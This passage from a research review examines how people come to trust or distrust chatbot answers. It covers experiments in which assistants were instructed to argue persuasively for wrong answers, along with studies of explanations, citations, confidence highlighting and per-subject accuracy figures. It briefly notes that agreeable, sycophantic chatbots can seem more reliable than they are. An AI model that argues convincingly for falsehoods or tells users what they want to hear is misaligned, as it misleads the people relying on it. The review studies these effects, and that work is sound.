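| 1 | yes | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | yes | 106 | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | no | 97 | 38% | – | 48% |
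| 4, AI adviser | yes | 140 | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | yes | 123 | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, people followed the helpful assistant significantly more than the unhelpful one (p = 0.005). The mixed assistant fell in between but did not differ significantly from either. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference (p = 0.858 for helpful versus unhelpful).

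Jones and colleagues ran these two experiments at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed that problem and gave the same result. The record had a large effect with feedback (p < 0.001) and no significant effect without it (p = 0.351), and the difference between the two effects was significant (p < 0.001). Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant's 10-point lead could easily be chance.

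However, the 67% in Experiment 3 is a bad outcome, because the assistant's last answer was always wrong and participants had started out right and nearly certain. Two thirds of the people who had seen the assistant proved right four times abandoned a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally accurate assistant without feedback. People learned from feedback how reliable the assistant had been, but it didn't help them notice that the fifth answer was wrong.

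In Experiment 1, 61% of participants switched to the unhelpful assistant's answer after seeing it proved wrong four times. Many had little idea of the answer themselves, but 61% is significantly more than the roughly 40% that the researchers calculated would switch by chance (p = 0.007). The same group rated their likelihood of following the assistant's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a similar split between attitude and behaviour. Its 26 participants trusted an LLM less when the interface matched its claims to evidence (p = 0.015), but they did not rely on it detectably less (p = 0.313).

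Participants in Experiment 1 also couldn't tell why the unhelpful assistant kept getting things wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the assistant was following instructions to mislead them.

### What people noticed without feedback

People without feedback resisted some false answers. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched answers 83% of the time if the assistant was helpful and 53% if it was unhelpful (p < 0.001). This gap was present from the first conversation, when the assistant had no track record, so they were probably responding to its arguments.

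The advantage of true answers depended on how sure people already were. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with an AI from all four experiments, using only conversations where the truth of the assistant's answer was independent of its record. They estimate that a true answer was only about 1 percentage point more likely than a false one to win over people who had been 50% confident, but 17 points more likely to win over people who had been 90% confident (p = 0.003 for the effect of confidence). They had not planned this analysis, but Experiment 4 included a planned test with confident participants, in which true answers did better overall (p = 0.002). For the AI adviser alone, the difference was 78% against 63% and not quite significant (p = 0.060).

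Nearly all of the advantage came from people who were right to begin with. The estimated chance that they would switch to a wrong answer on the assistant's advice fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. In *Misplaced Trust*, a study of 175 adults and an older kind of AI, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) also found that people followed wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right, even if they knew a lot about machine learning.

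People caught some of the unhelpful assistant's errors in Experiment 2 but still followed it just as readily at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

The design suggests another reason. The unhelpful assistant defended four wrong answers, but the participant already believed two of them. Participants rejected about one of the other two on average. If they kept their answers whenever the assistant agreed with them, the assistant would have seemed right about three times out of four. It would then be reasonable to follow its advice on a question where they were nearly guessing. This explanation works less well for Experiment 3, where participants were almost certain of their final answer.

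### Why people learned without feedback in earlier experiments

Psychologists had already found that people can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. In Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 46 people judged which of two boxes briefly shown on a screen held more dots, then heard from one of four computerized advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Over 500 trials, the more accurate advisers had more influence, even on the 23 people who got no feedback on individual trials. Feedback made no significant difference, but with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

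Pescetelli and Yeung think people use agreement as a substitute for feedback. Suppose a user is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. On a question with two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A better adviser agrees with the user more often, but only if the user does better than guessing.

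| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with one who is right 60% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 59% | 55% | 52% | 4 points |
| 71% | 63% | 54% | 8 points |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |

People can also learn faster by taking their own confidence into account. A tenant who is certain that she paid her deposit in March should lower her trust in a chatbot that gives the date as April, but lower it less if she is unsure.

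*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports experiments that test the table well, although they were designed for another purpose. Participants tried two advisers and then chose which one to hear from. On the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time alone and had 60 trials with each adviser, so the better adviser should have agreed with them about five more times than the other. They chose the better adviser 57% of the time (p = 0.003). On questions about the dates of historical events, they were right only 59% of the time alone and had 15 trials with each adviser, so the expected difference was only about half an agreement. They chose the better adviser 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Other participants, who received feedback on the history questions, chose the better adviser 67% of the time (p = 0.002).

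In Jones and colleagues' first four conversations, people had no such clue. Each participant had been right on two of the questions and wrong on two, and every assistant agreed with them exactly twice. Weighting agreement by confidence wouldn't have helped much, because the researchers had picked right and wrong answers that participants felt sure of. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept people from learning. Their result shows that participants did not identify the unhelpful assistant from its arguments in a few conversations. It does not show that people can never learn without feedback. A housing lawyer could learn a good deal about a chatbot from how often it contradicts her on tenancy law, but the tenant could not, because he is close to guessing.

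How much an answer reveals about an adviser's knowledge also depends on its form. Jones and colleagues point to an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the years of historical events and adapted to their advisers without feedback. Anyone with a rough idea of when the US Constitution was written can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is wrong. If the adviser only has to say "before" or "after" some year, his answer reveals much less about how much he knows.

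Judging an adviser by agreement instead of accuracy can mislead a user when the adviser shares her mistakes or tells her what she wants to hear. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. People without feedback rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent (p < 0.001), and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Jaquiery and Yeung let people choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. People chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time with feedback and 49% of the time without it. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could therefore seem more reliable than it is, especially to users who are often wrong.

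### Whether trust starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". In Experiment 4, when the AI disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer, although they had been about 90% confident in their own on average. After four conversations with a helpful AI, 90% switched, which was not a significant rise (p = 0.217). People who received feedback on the mistakes of an AI that gave mixed advice followed it only 55% of the time by the end.

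The evidence that trust falls is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't rise. The AI defended a true answer in about 80% of the first conversations in this comparison but only half of the last ones, and true answers are easier to defend. Jones and colleagues therefore used the first conversations with the mixed AI instead, where true and false answers were equally common. In this fairer comparison, agreement rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), though another version of the analysis gave a weaker result (p = 0.098). A good record probably raises reliance somewhat, but a rate that starts at 83% can't rise much further.

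What starts high may also be the power of the AI's arguments more than trust in AI. In Experiment 3, people with feedback who saw only a hint followed it about 30% of the time when it first contradicted them, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation. (The instructions did describe the hints as coming from an "experimental" assistant, which may have put people off.)

Research on human advisers is partly consistent with this. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) report that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Leong (2017) notes that people can believe in an adviser's expertise before hearing any predictions, which can lead them to accept bad advice.

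Trust can also grow in tasks like writing, which rarely have a correct answer that would expose the AI's mistakes. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people wrote with the help of an LLM, and their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale.

However, a fall in trust doesn't always make people's judgment more accurate. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Ragan, 2026), people corrected a system's mistakes. On tasks with a correct answer, giving corrections made people trust the system less and think it less accurate, even when the corrections had improved it. People who often correct a chatbot may be slow to notice when it gets better.

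### AI advisers against human ones

Over all five conversations in Experiment 4, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time (p < 0.001). These figures include conversations where the adviser agreed with participants from the start. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the rates calculated from the table are about 71% for the AI and 48% for the human advisers.

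The AI's advantage probably came from what it wrote, not from a preference for advice from a machine. The researchers referred to both kinds of adviser only as "an advisor". Most people who talked to the AI recognized it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. Those who thought so followed the advice about as often as those who didn't (51% and 47%, p = 0.64). The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers.

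The human advisers were also at a disadvantage because they were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they themselves had given. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity", in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A physics teacher would probably have done better than these advisers, and a comparison with experts would be more useful to someone choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer.

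People followed the AI with a helpful record much more than the one with a mixed record (90% against 55%, p < 0.001), but they followed the helpful human only slightly more than the mixed one (51% against 45%, p = 0.500). The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Perhaps people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, or perhaps the human advisers explained their correct answers so badly that they got little credit for them.

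### How far these results reach

The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one American university. Experiment 4 used a broader group of adults, but they all got feedback. Nobody earned anything for being right, and the instructions told people not to look things up. Conversations in Experiment 1 averaged 1.2 minutes. Someone with a deposit at stake would probably take longer and might check the statute.

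The questions also favoured the assistant, because people's intuitions about them were often wrong. Even among the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were incorrect. Users who ask about subjects they partly know might catch more errors.

It is harder to say how the instruction to argue a side affected the results. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake has not been told to defend its answer, so it may hedge or back down when a user objects. But having to defend a falsehood sometimes led the assistant to reveal that it was wrong. Across the four experiments, the AI dropped its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, and in 54% of those about the sourdough starter. All of these cases involved GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never backed down in its 702 conversations, although the researchers had removed the sourdough question by then. If newer models are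 as steady, users will see even fewer signs of error.

Most people followed the unhelpful assistant in Experiment 2, even though the consent form mentioned deception and the instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct. These features should have made them more suspicious than ordinary users are.

### Whether experienced users judge better

Outside the laboratory, people can get feedback by checking answers themselves. *Verification Without Distrust* points out that chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with other sources, which is often impossible with other decision aids. But in *The Decision to Verify*, some participants checked a chatbot's information using the same chatbot.

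There seems to be no direct evidence on whether months of use make people better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. The closest large study is Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which found that more experienced users of Claude were more likely to have successful conversations. The report used data from a million conversations in February 2026. Experienced users were those with at least six months' use, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that their success rate was about 4 percentage points higher after adjusting for task type, model and country.

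But Claude judged from the transcripts whether each conversation had succeeded, so a conversation in which a tenant thanked it for the wrong deadline could count as a success. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude before six months were up, which would make the remaining users look more skilled.

Programmers are a better group to study, because they can often tell whether a program works by running it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They may have learned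 when the agent needs watching, but researchers would need to check whether the interruptions came when it was making a mistake to show this.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found greater trust in ChatGPT among university students who used it often and among those who understood less about how it works. Good experiences could have raised the frequent users' trust, but people who trust a chatbot are also likely to use it more. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls for studies that follow users over time. Some of its participants said they checked LLM output completely yet accepted its summaries uncritically, so such studies would need to record what people do as well as what they report.

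## Explanations, sources and conflicting answers

When the tenant asks about her deposit, the chatbot may give reasons for its answer, link to a web page or mark a sentence as doubtful. These aids apply to a specific answer, unlike a record of how often the chatbot has been right, so they could help her decide whether to trust that answer.

An aid can change how much people trust a chatbot without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and adding an explanation raises these figures to 80% and 60%. People now accept more answers, but they are no better at picking the right ones because the gap between the two figures is still 20 points. A useful aid widens that gap. The general warning made user A accept fewer answers, also without making them better at picking the right ones.

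### Why an argument for a wrong answer persuades

A convincing argument is good evidence only if it would have been harder to produce for a false conclusion. Suppose a law student is right half the time, and gives a convincing explanation for 80% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones. Someone who hears a convincing explanation from her should be 80% sure that she is right. An LLM may argue almost as well for a wrong answer as for a right one. If it is also right half the time, but gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation should make the listener only 51% sure. People who judge the LLM's explanation as they would judge the student's will trust it far too much.

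Readers who know the subject can check the steps of an AI system's explanation, but other readers have to go by its fluency and detail, and LLMs are good at producing both. Developers also train LLMs on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards explanations that satisfy readers.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on people who could roughly follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

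The researchers randomly divided them into five groups:

- **Answer only.** This group saw no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace.** This group saw the text that R1 had produced while working on the problem.
- **Summary.** This group saw a short version of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.
- **One-sided explanation.** The researchers gave another model the problem and R1's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct.
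- **Two-sided explanation.** The other model listed reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
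| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. The table doesn't fully support this. One-sided explanations did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, so the gap between the two was as wide as with two-sided explanations. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

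The researchers' main measure was "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts. It was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces, 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones, although the researchers write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it.

All these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Each percentage in the table comes from about a hundred judgments, and the two-sided group accepted only about seven fewer wrong answers than the group with no explanation. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 20 points, which is larger than any of the changes.

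After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and only 57% of the traces, even though the model that wrote the one-sided explanations was given only R1's answer, not how R1 reached it. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they didn't. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they didn't (67%), so feeling that they understood was no sign that they had judged well.

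### Whether arguments on both sides help

A two-sided explanation could work if the case against a wrong answer tends to be stronger than the case against a right one. In one of the study's examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was that someone might misapply a rule, get a sign wrong or forget to halve the result. A careful reader would notice that the explanation listed possible mistakes without showing that R1 had made any of them. A reader who couldn't follow the maths would see only that there were objections, and might trust the answer less whether it was right or wrong.

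The results for people with different levels of knowledge fit this account, although the groups were even smaller. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, 64% of judgments were correct with a two-sided explanation and 47% with no explanation. Among people who said they couldn't solve it, who are more like the tenant, 57% were correct with a two-sided explanation, 47% with no explanation and 59% with traces.

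Many chatbots already explain their answers, so a developer who adds two-sided explanations would usually be replacing one-sided ones. In this experiment, people with two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers 11.1 percentage points less often than people with one-sided ones, but they also accepted right answers 6.3 points less often. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the same calculation as for hedges shows that the change helps only when more than about 36% of answers are wrong. R1's answers were wrong half the time. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, readers would accept about one fewer wrong answer per hundred answers and reject nearly six more right ones. It would therefore make more sense to add the opposing case only when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

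### Links to sources

The page the chatbot links to is usually someone else's work, so it may not repeat the chatbot's mistake, but the tenant has to open the page to find out.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations in the same experiment. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and participants saw the answer from Theta, the made-up LLM that Chen and colleagues later reused. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links and some with both.

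| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations mainly made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). This is stronger evidence than the results for two-sided explanations because each figure comes from 308 judgments.

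Adding an explanation to an answer that already had links raised agreement with wrong answers by about 9 points and with right ones by about 6. An explanation may satisfy people enough that they don't look further. People opened links slightly less often when the answer included an explanation, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened at least one for only 26% of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still agreed with it 63% of the time. They chose the right answer the other 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any, and 20% when there were no links. Opening links probably helped, but people who chose to open them may also have been more careful to begin with.

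Users also can't count on links being this good. Kim and colleagues took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant, and that most of the information in them seemed accurate. A wrong answer from Theta therefore often came with a page that could correct it. But if a chatbot gets a wrong deadline from an outdated web page and links to that page, the tenant who opens the link will find the same wrong deadline.

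### Citations that people don't check

People seem to check sources even less often elsewhere. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. On every chatbot, the students clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references and hovered over fewer than a quarter. With ChatGPT, they clicked on about 12%. The rate is lower still in ordinary searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data from 900 American adults. According to *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, which quotes Pew's findings, people clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had a summary.

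A citation can affect people who don't open it. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy to the participants, but they didn't feel they had to check the citations. When they did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot.

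In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and received answers with no citations, one or five. To test whether relevance mattered, the researchers gave some participants citations taken from other people's questions. These random citations still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

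People could see the web address behind a citation by holding the cursor over it, but they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked a random citation, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So a quick look at the address may be enough to remove the trust that an irrelevant citation creates. But people who check may be more sceptical to begin with, and they couldn't tell from the address alone that a relevant-looking page fails to support the claim.

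In a much larger experiment, people didn't seem to notice bad links at all. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Adding references raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links raised both about as much as valid ones. Much of the trust therefore came from the presence of a link and not from what it led to. The result doesn't show that people believed false answers, because a broken link can accompany a true one.

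A company may have a commercial reason to add citations. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users comparing chatbots that search the web preferred answers that cited more sources. But *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), using 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, found that AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search did.

Quoting the relevant passage next to the claim can make checking easier. The tenant could then compare the chatbot's deadline with the sentence in the statute without leaving the page. People whom Warren and colleagues interviewed liked these designs because they could see exactly which part came from the source. But the *PaperTrail* experiment suggested that making evidence easier to see may lower trust without changing what people do. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared full source texts, retrieved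 passages and LLM explanations, and found preliminary evidence that inappropriate reliance is worse when the answer is complex.

### Contradictions and errors

The tenant can't tell whether thirty days is the right deadline without knowing the law, but if the same answer later gives forty-five, she can see from the text alone that something is wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = 0.002). The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so people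 may have found those questions easier for other reasons.

The later experiment by Chen and colleagues had a similar result. People agreed with Theta 62% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and about 89% of the time when it didn't. The second figure is inferred from the overall rate of about 75%, given that half of the explanations contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues summarize the findings of Kim's team as showing that people are more sensitive to an LLM's consistency than to its correctness.

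In both experiments, most people still agreed with an answer that came with a contradictory explanation. Some may not have read closely, and others may have had no better basis for judging the answer. Consistency is also a limited guide to accuracy, since nine of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction for even a careful reader to notice. Kim and colleagues had no contradictory explanations for right answers, so their experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept correct answers.

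### Showing that repeated runs disagree

A chatbot might give a different deadline if the tenant asked again, but she normally sees only one answer. An interface could send her question to the model ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and report that eight gave thirty days and two gave forty-five. It could also split the answer she sees into separate claims and colour those that few of the other runs support, to mark them as doubtful.

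How much this could help depends on how often wrong answers change from run to run. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its runs disagree on 10 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. If the tenant looks up those 22 answers, she finds 12 of the 20 errors. Of the other 78 answers, 70 are right, or about 90%, compared with 80% overall. But the remaining eight are wrong every time, and she can't tell from the display which they are. If she takes ten matching answers as proof, she could trust these errors more than she would have without the display.

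The evidence on how people react when different runs give conflicting answers is less direct. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One participant had to find out whether Tesla launched its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the conflict, questioned ChatGPT for three more rounds and reached the right answer.

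But asking again doesn't always expose a mistake. In the second half of the session, participants tried the same questions with follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. They ended up with the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for a rise was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Showing users ten matching runs could also raise their confidence.

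### Marking the doubtful parts

In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants saw AI answers with coloured highlighting. One version marked the model's low-confidence passages in orange, and another also marked its high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust in the answer, and the orange-only version lowered it more. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answer than those who saw plain answers, so the highlighting didn't seem to prompt them to check. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they trusted the green passages more than the orange ones.

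In other experiments, marking passages affected trust in different ways but did not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking individual tokens only made people agree with the AI more. Warren and colleagues describe another study in which highlighting uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers.

Warren and colleagues tested simpler signals, such as a label or a percentage showing the AI's confidence in the whole answer. Each of their 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The researchers assigned high or low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

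On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence label, which was meaningless, therefore affected their ratings as much as whether the answer was right, though neither had much effect. The label changed ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, as one would expect. A label that tracked accuracy could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not by much if they responded to it this weakly.

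People may also misunderstand what such a signal means. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so nobody needed to check it again. Marking the deadline itself and adding "look this up in the statute" would at least show the tenant what to do. Researchers could test this design by letting people open the statute and counting how often they do so when the marked deadline is right and when it is wrong.

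## Telling users where a system is reliable

A mark on the deadline is a warning about one answer. The company could also tell the tenant in advance how often its chatbot gets tenancy questions right, show her some of the chatbot's typical mistakes, or ask her to write down her own guess before the chatbot answers. Researchers have tried most of these ideas on older AI systems that classify pictures or predict outcomes, and a few of them on chatbots.

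### One figure for everything

The simplest design is a single percentage, such as "right 90% of the time". *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people follow an AI system more when its stated accuracy is higher. Participants predicted whether someone wanted to see their date again, then saw the system's prediction and could change their own.

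*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that people who saw no accuracy figure agreed with the system on about 75% of their final decisions. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, and one of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

This caution lowers users' accuracy. The question has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a right prediction is wrong. A person who follows a 95% accurate system 80% of the time can be right at most 85% of the time, and only if they reject all of its mistakes. If they reject predictions at random, they would be right 77% of the time.

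One possible reason is that people don't grasp what the percentage means. He et al. tested this on 281 people who judged loan applications with help from an AI that was 75% accurate. Comparing the figure to something more familiar did not significantly change how much they relied on the AI, even among people who were bad with numbers. A second study with 248 people gave the same result. The researchers suspect that people understand the figure but overestimate their own skill at the task.

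Experience with a system can also override its stated accuracy. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, stated accuracy no longer had an effect once participants learned, halfway through, how the system had done on their own cases. The tenant rarely gets such feedback, so a published figure could influence her for longer than it influenced these participants. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that both stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow a model more than the model's confidence did.

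### Two subjects, two figures

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on grammar and 70% of the time on local tax rules. A small business owner asks it 80 grammar questions and 20 tax questions. The assistant makes 4 mistakes on grammar and 6 on tax, so it is right 90% of the time overall. Suppose also that checking an answer always reveals any mistake in it.

| What the user sees and does | Answers checked | Errors accepted |
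|---|---|---|
| One figure (90%), checks nothing | 0 | 10 |
| One figure, checks 20 answers at random | 20 | 8 |
| Two figures, checks the tax answers | 20 | 4 |
| One figure, checks everything | 100 | 0 |

The second and third users do the same amount of work, but the third finds three times as many errors. The 90% figure also applies only to this mix of questions. An accountant who asks the same assistant only about tax would get 70%, and she couldn't tell that from the pooled figure.

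Whether the second figure changes what a user should do depends on how much harm a mistake causes. Checking an answer is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the effort of checking. If a mistake is five times as bad as having to do a check, a user who sees only the 90% figure should check nothing, since 0.1 × 5 is less than 1. A user who sees both figures should check the tax answers, since 0.3 × 5 is 1.5. If a mistake is 15 times as bad as a check, the first user should check all 100 answers, while the second can still skip the grammar answers. If a mistake is less than about three times or more than 20 times as bad, the second figure doesn't change what a user should do.

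In practice, a mistake about tax probably does more harm than a misplaced comma. A sensible user might therefore check the tax answers first even without knowing they are less reliable, so she may gain less from the second figure than the table shows.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which analyses AI that is good at some tasks and bad at similar ones, puts the general point mathematically. Let *U* be the expected benefit of using the AI for a task, which is negative if the user would be better off without it. Someone who uses the AI for every task gets the average of *U*. Someone who knows *U* for each task can skip the tasks where it is negative and gets the average of max(*U*, 0), which can't be lower. This assumes the user knows *U* perfectly, and real figures would only approximate it.

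Reliability figures for each subject could also make people less likely to trust a system on one task because it did well on another, or to ask a good model questions it can't answer reliably, the problem Vafa and colleagues described.

### What people did with figures for each kind of case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, compared giving users only an AI's overall accuracy with also giving its accuracy in weak areas. Their 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. A third had no AI. Another third had an AI and read that it was 90% accurate. The rest read this too, but whenever a case was of a type the AI handled badly, they also saw a warning such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

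Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in the other. (Its real accuracy was therefore 73%, not 90%, because the researchers needed enough weak cases in a short session.)

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks between people who had an AI with the descriptions and people who had an AI without them. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the descriptions can significantly improve decisions, because people who saw them beat people with no AI on two of the tasks. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of having an AI. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the descriptions.

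The warning helped most clearly on pictures of two similar woodpeckers, which the AI identified correctly one time in five. People who saw only the AI's overall accuracy did significantly worse than people with no AI, and the warning removed the difference. Most people can tell the woodpeckers apart if they look carefully, and the warning gave them a reason to do so.

Warnings didn't help in the same way on the fake-review task, where participants' accuracy did not improve significantly on the reviews the AI usually got wrong. A review is either real or fake, so anyone who read that the AI judged 20% of those reviews correctly could have reversed its answers and been right 80% of the time. Perhaps it feels wrong to do the opposite of what an adviser recommends. The tenant can't correct the deadline from her own knowledge, so a warning that the chatbot is weak on tenancy law would be more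 useful to her with a link to the statute.

These were specialized systems with scripted answers. No published experiment appears to have told users how accurate a general chatbot is on each subject and then measured which of its answers they accepted.

### Teaching people where a model fails

A company could instead teach users about the weak areas before they start. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) was an early test of this with an older kind of AI. People worked through examples chosen to show where the AI succeeded and failed. About half of them correctly identified its weak area, and their performance improved.

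*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested short written rules about when to rely on an AI. The rules helped people classifying images with an AI, but not people answering MMLU questions with GPT-3.5.

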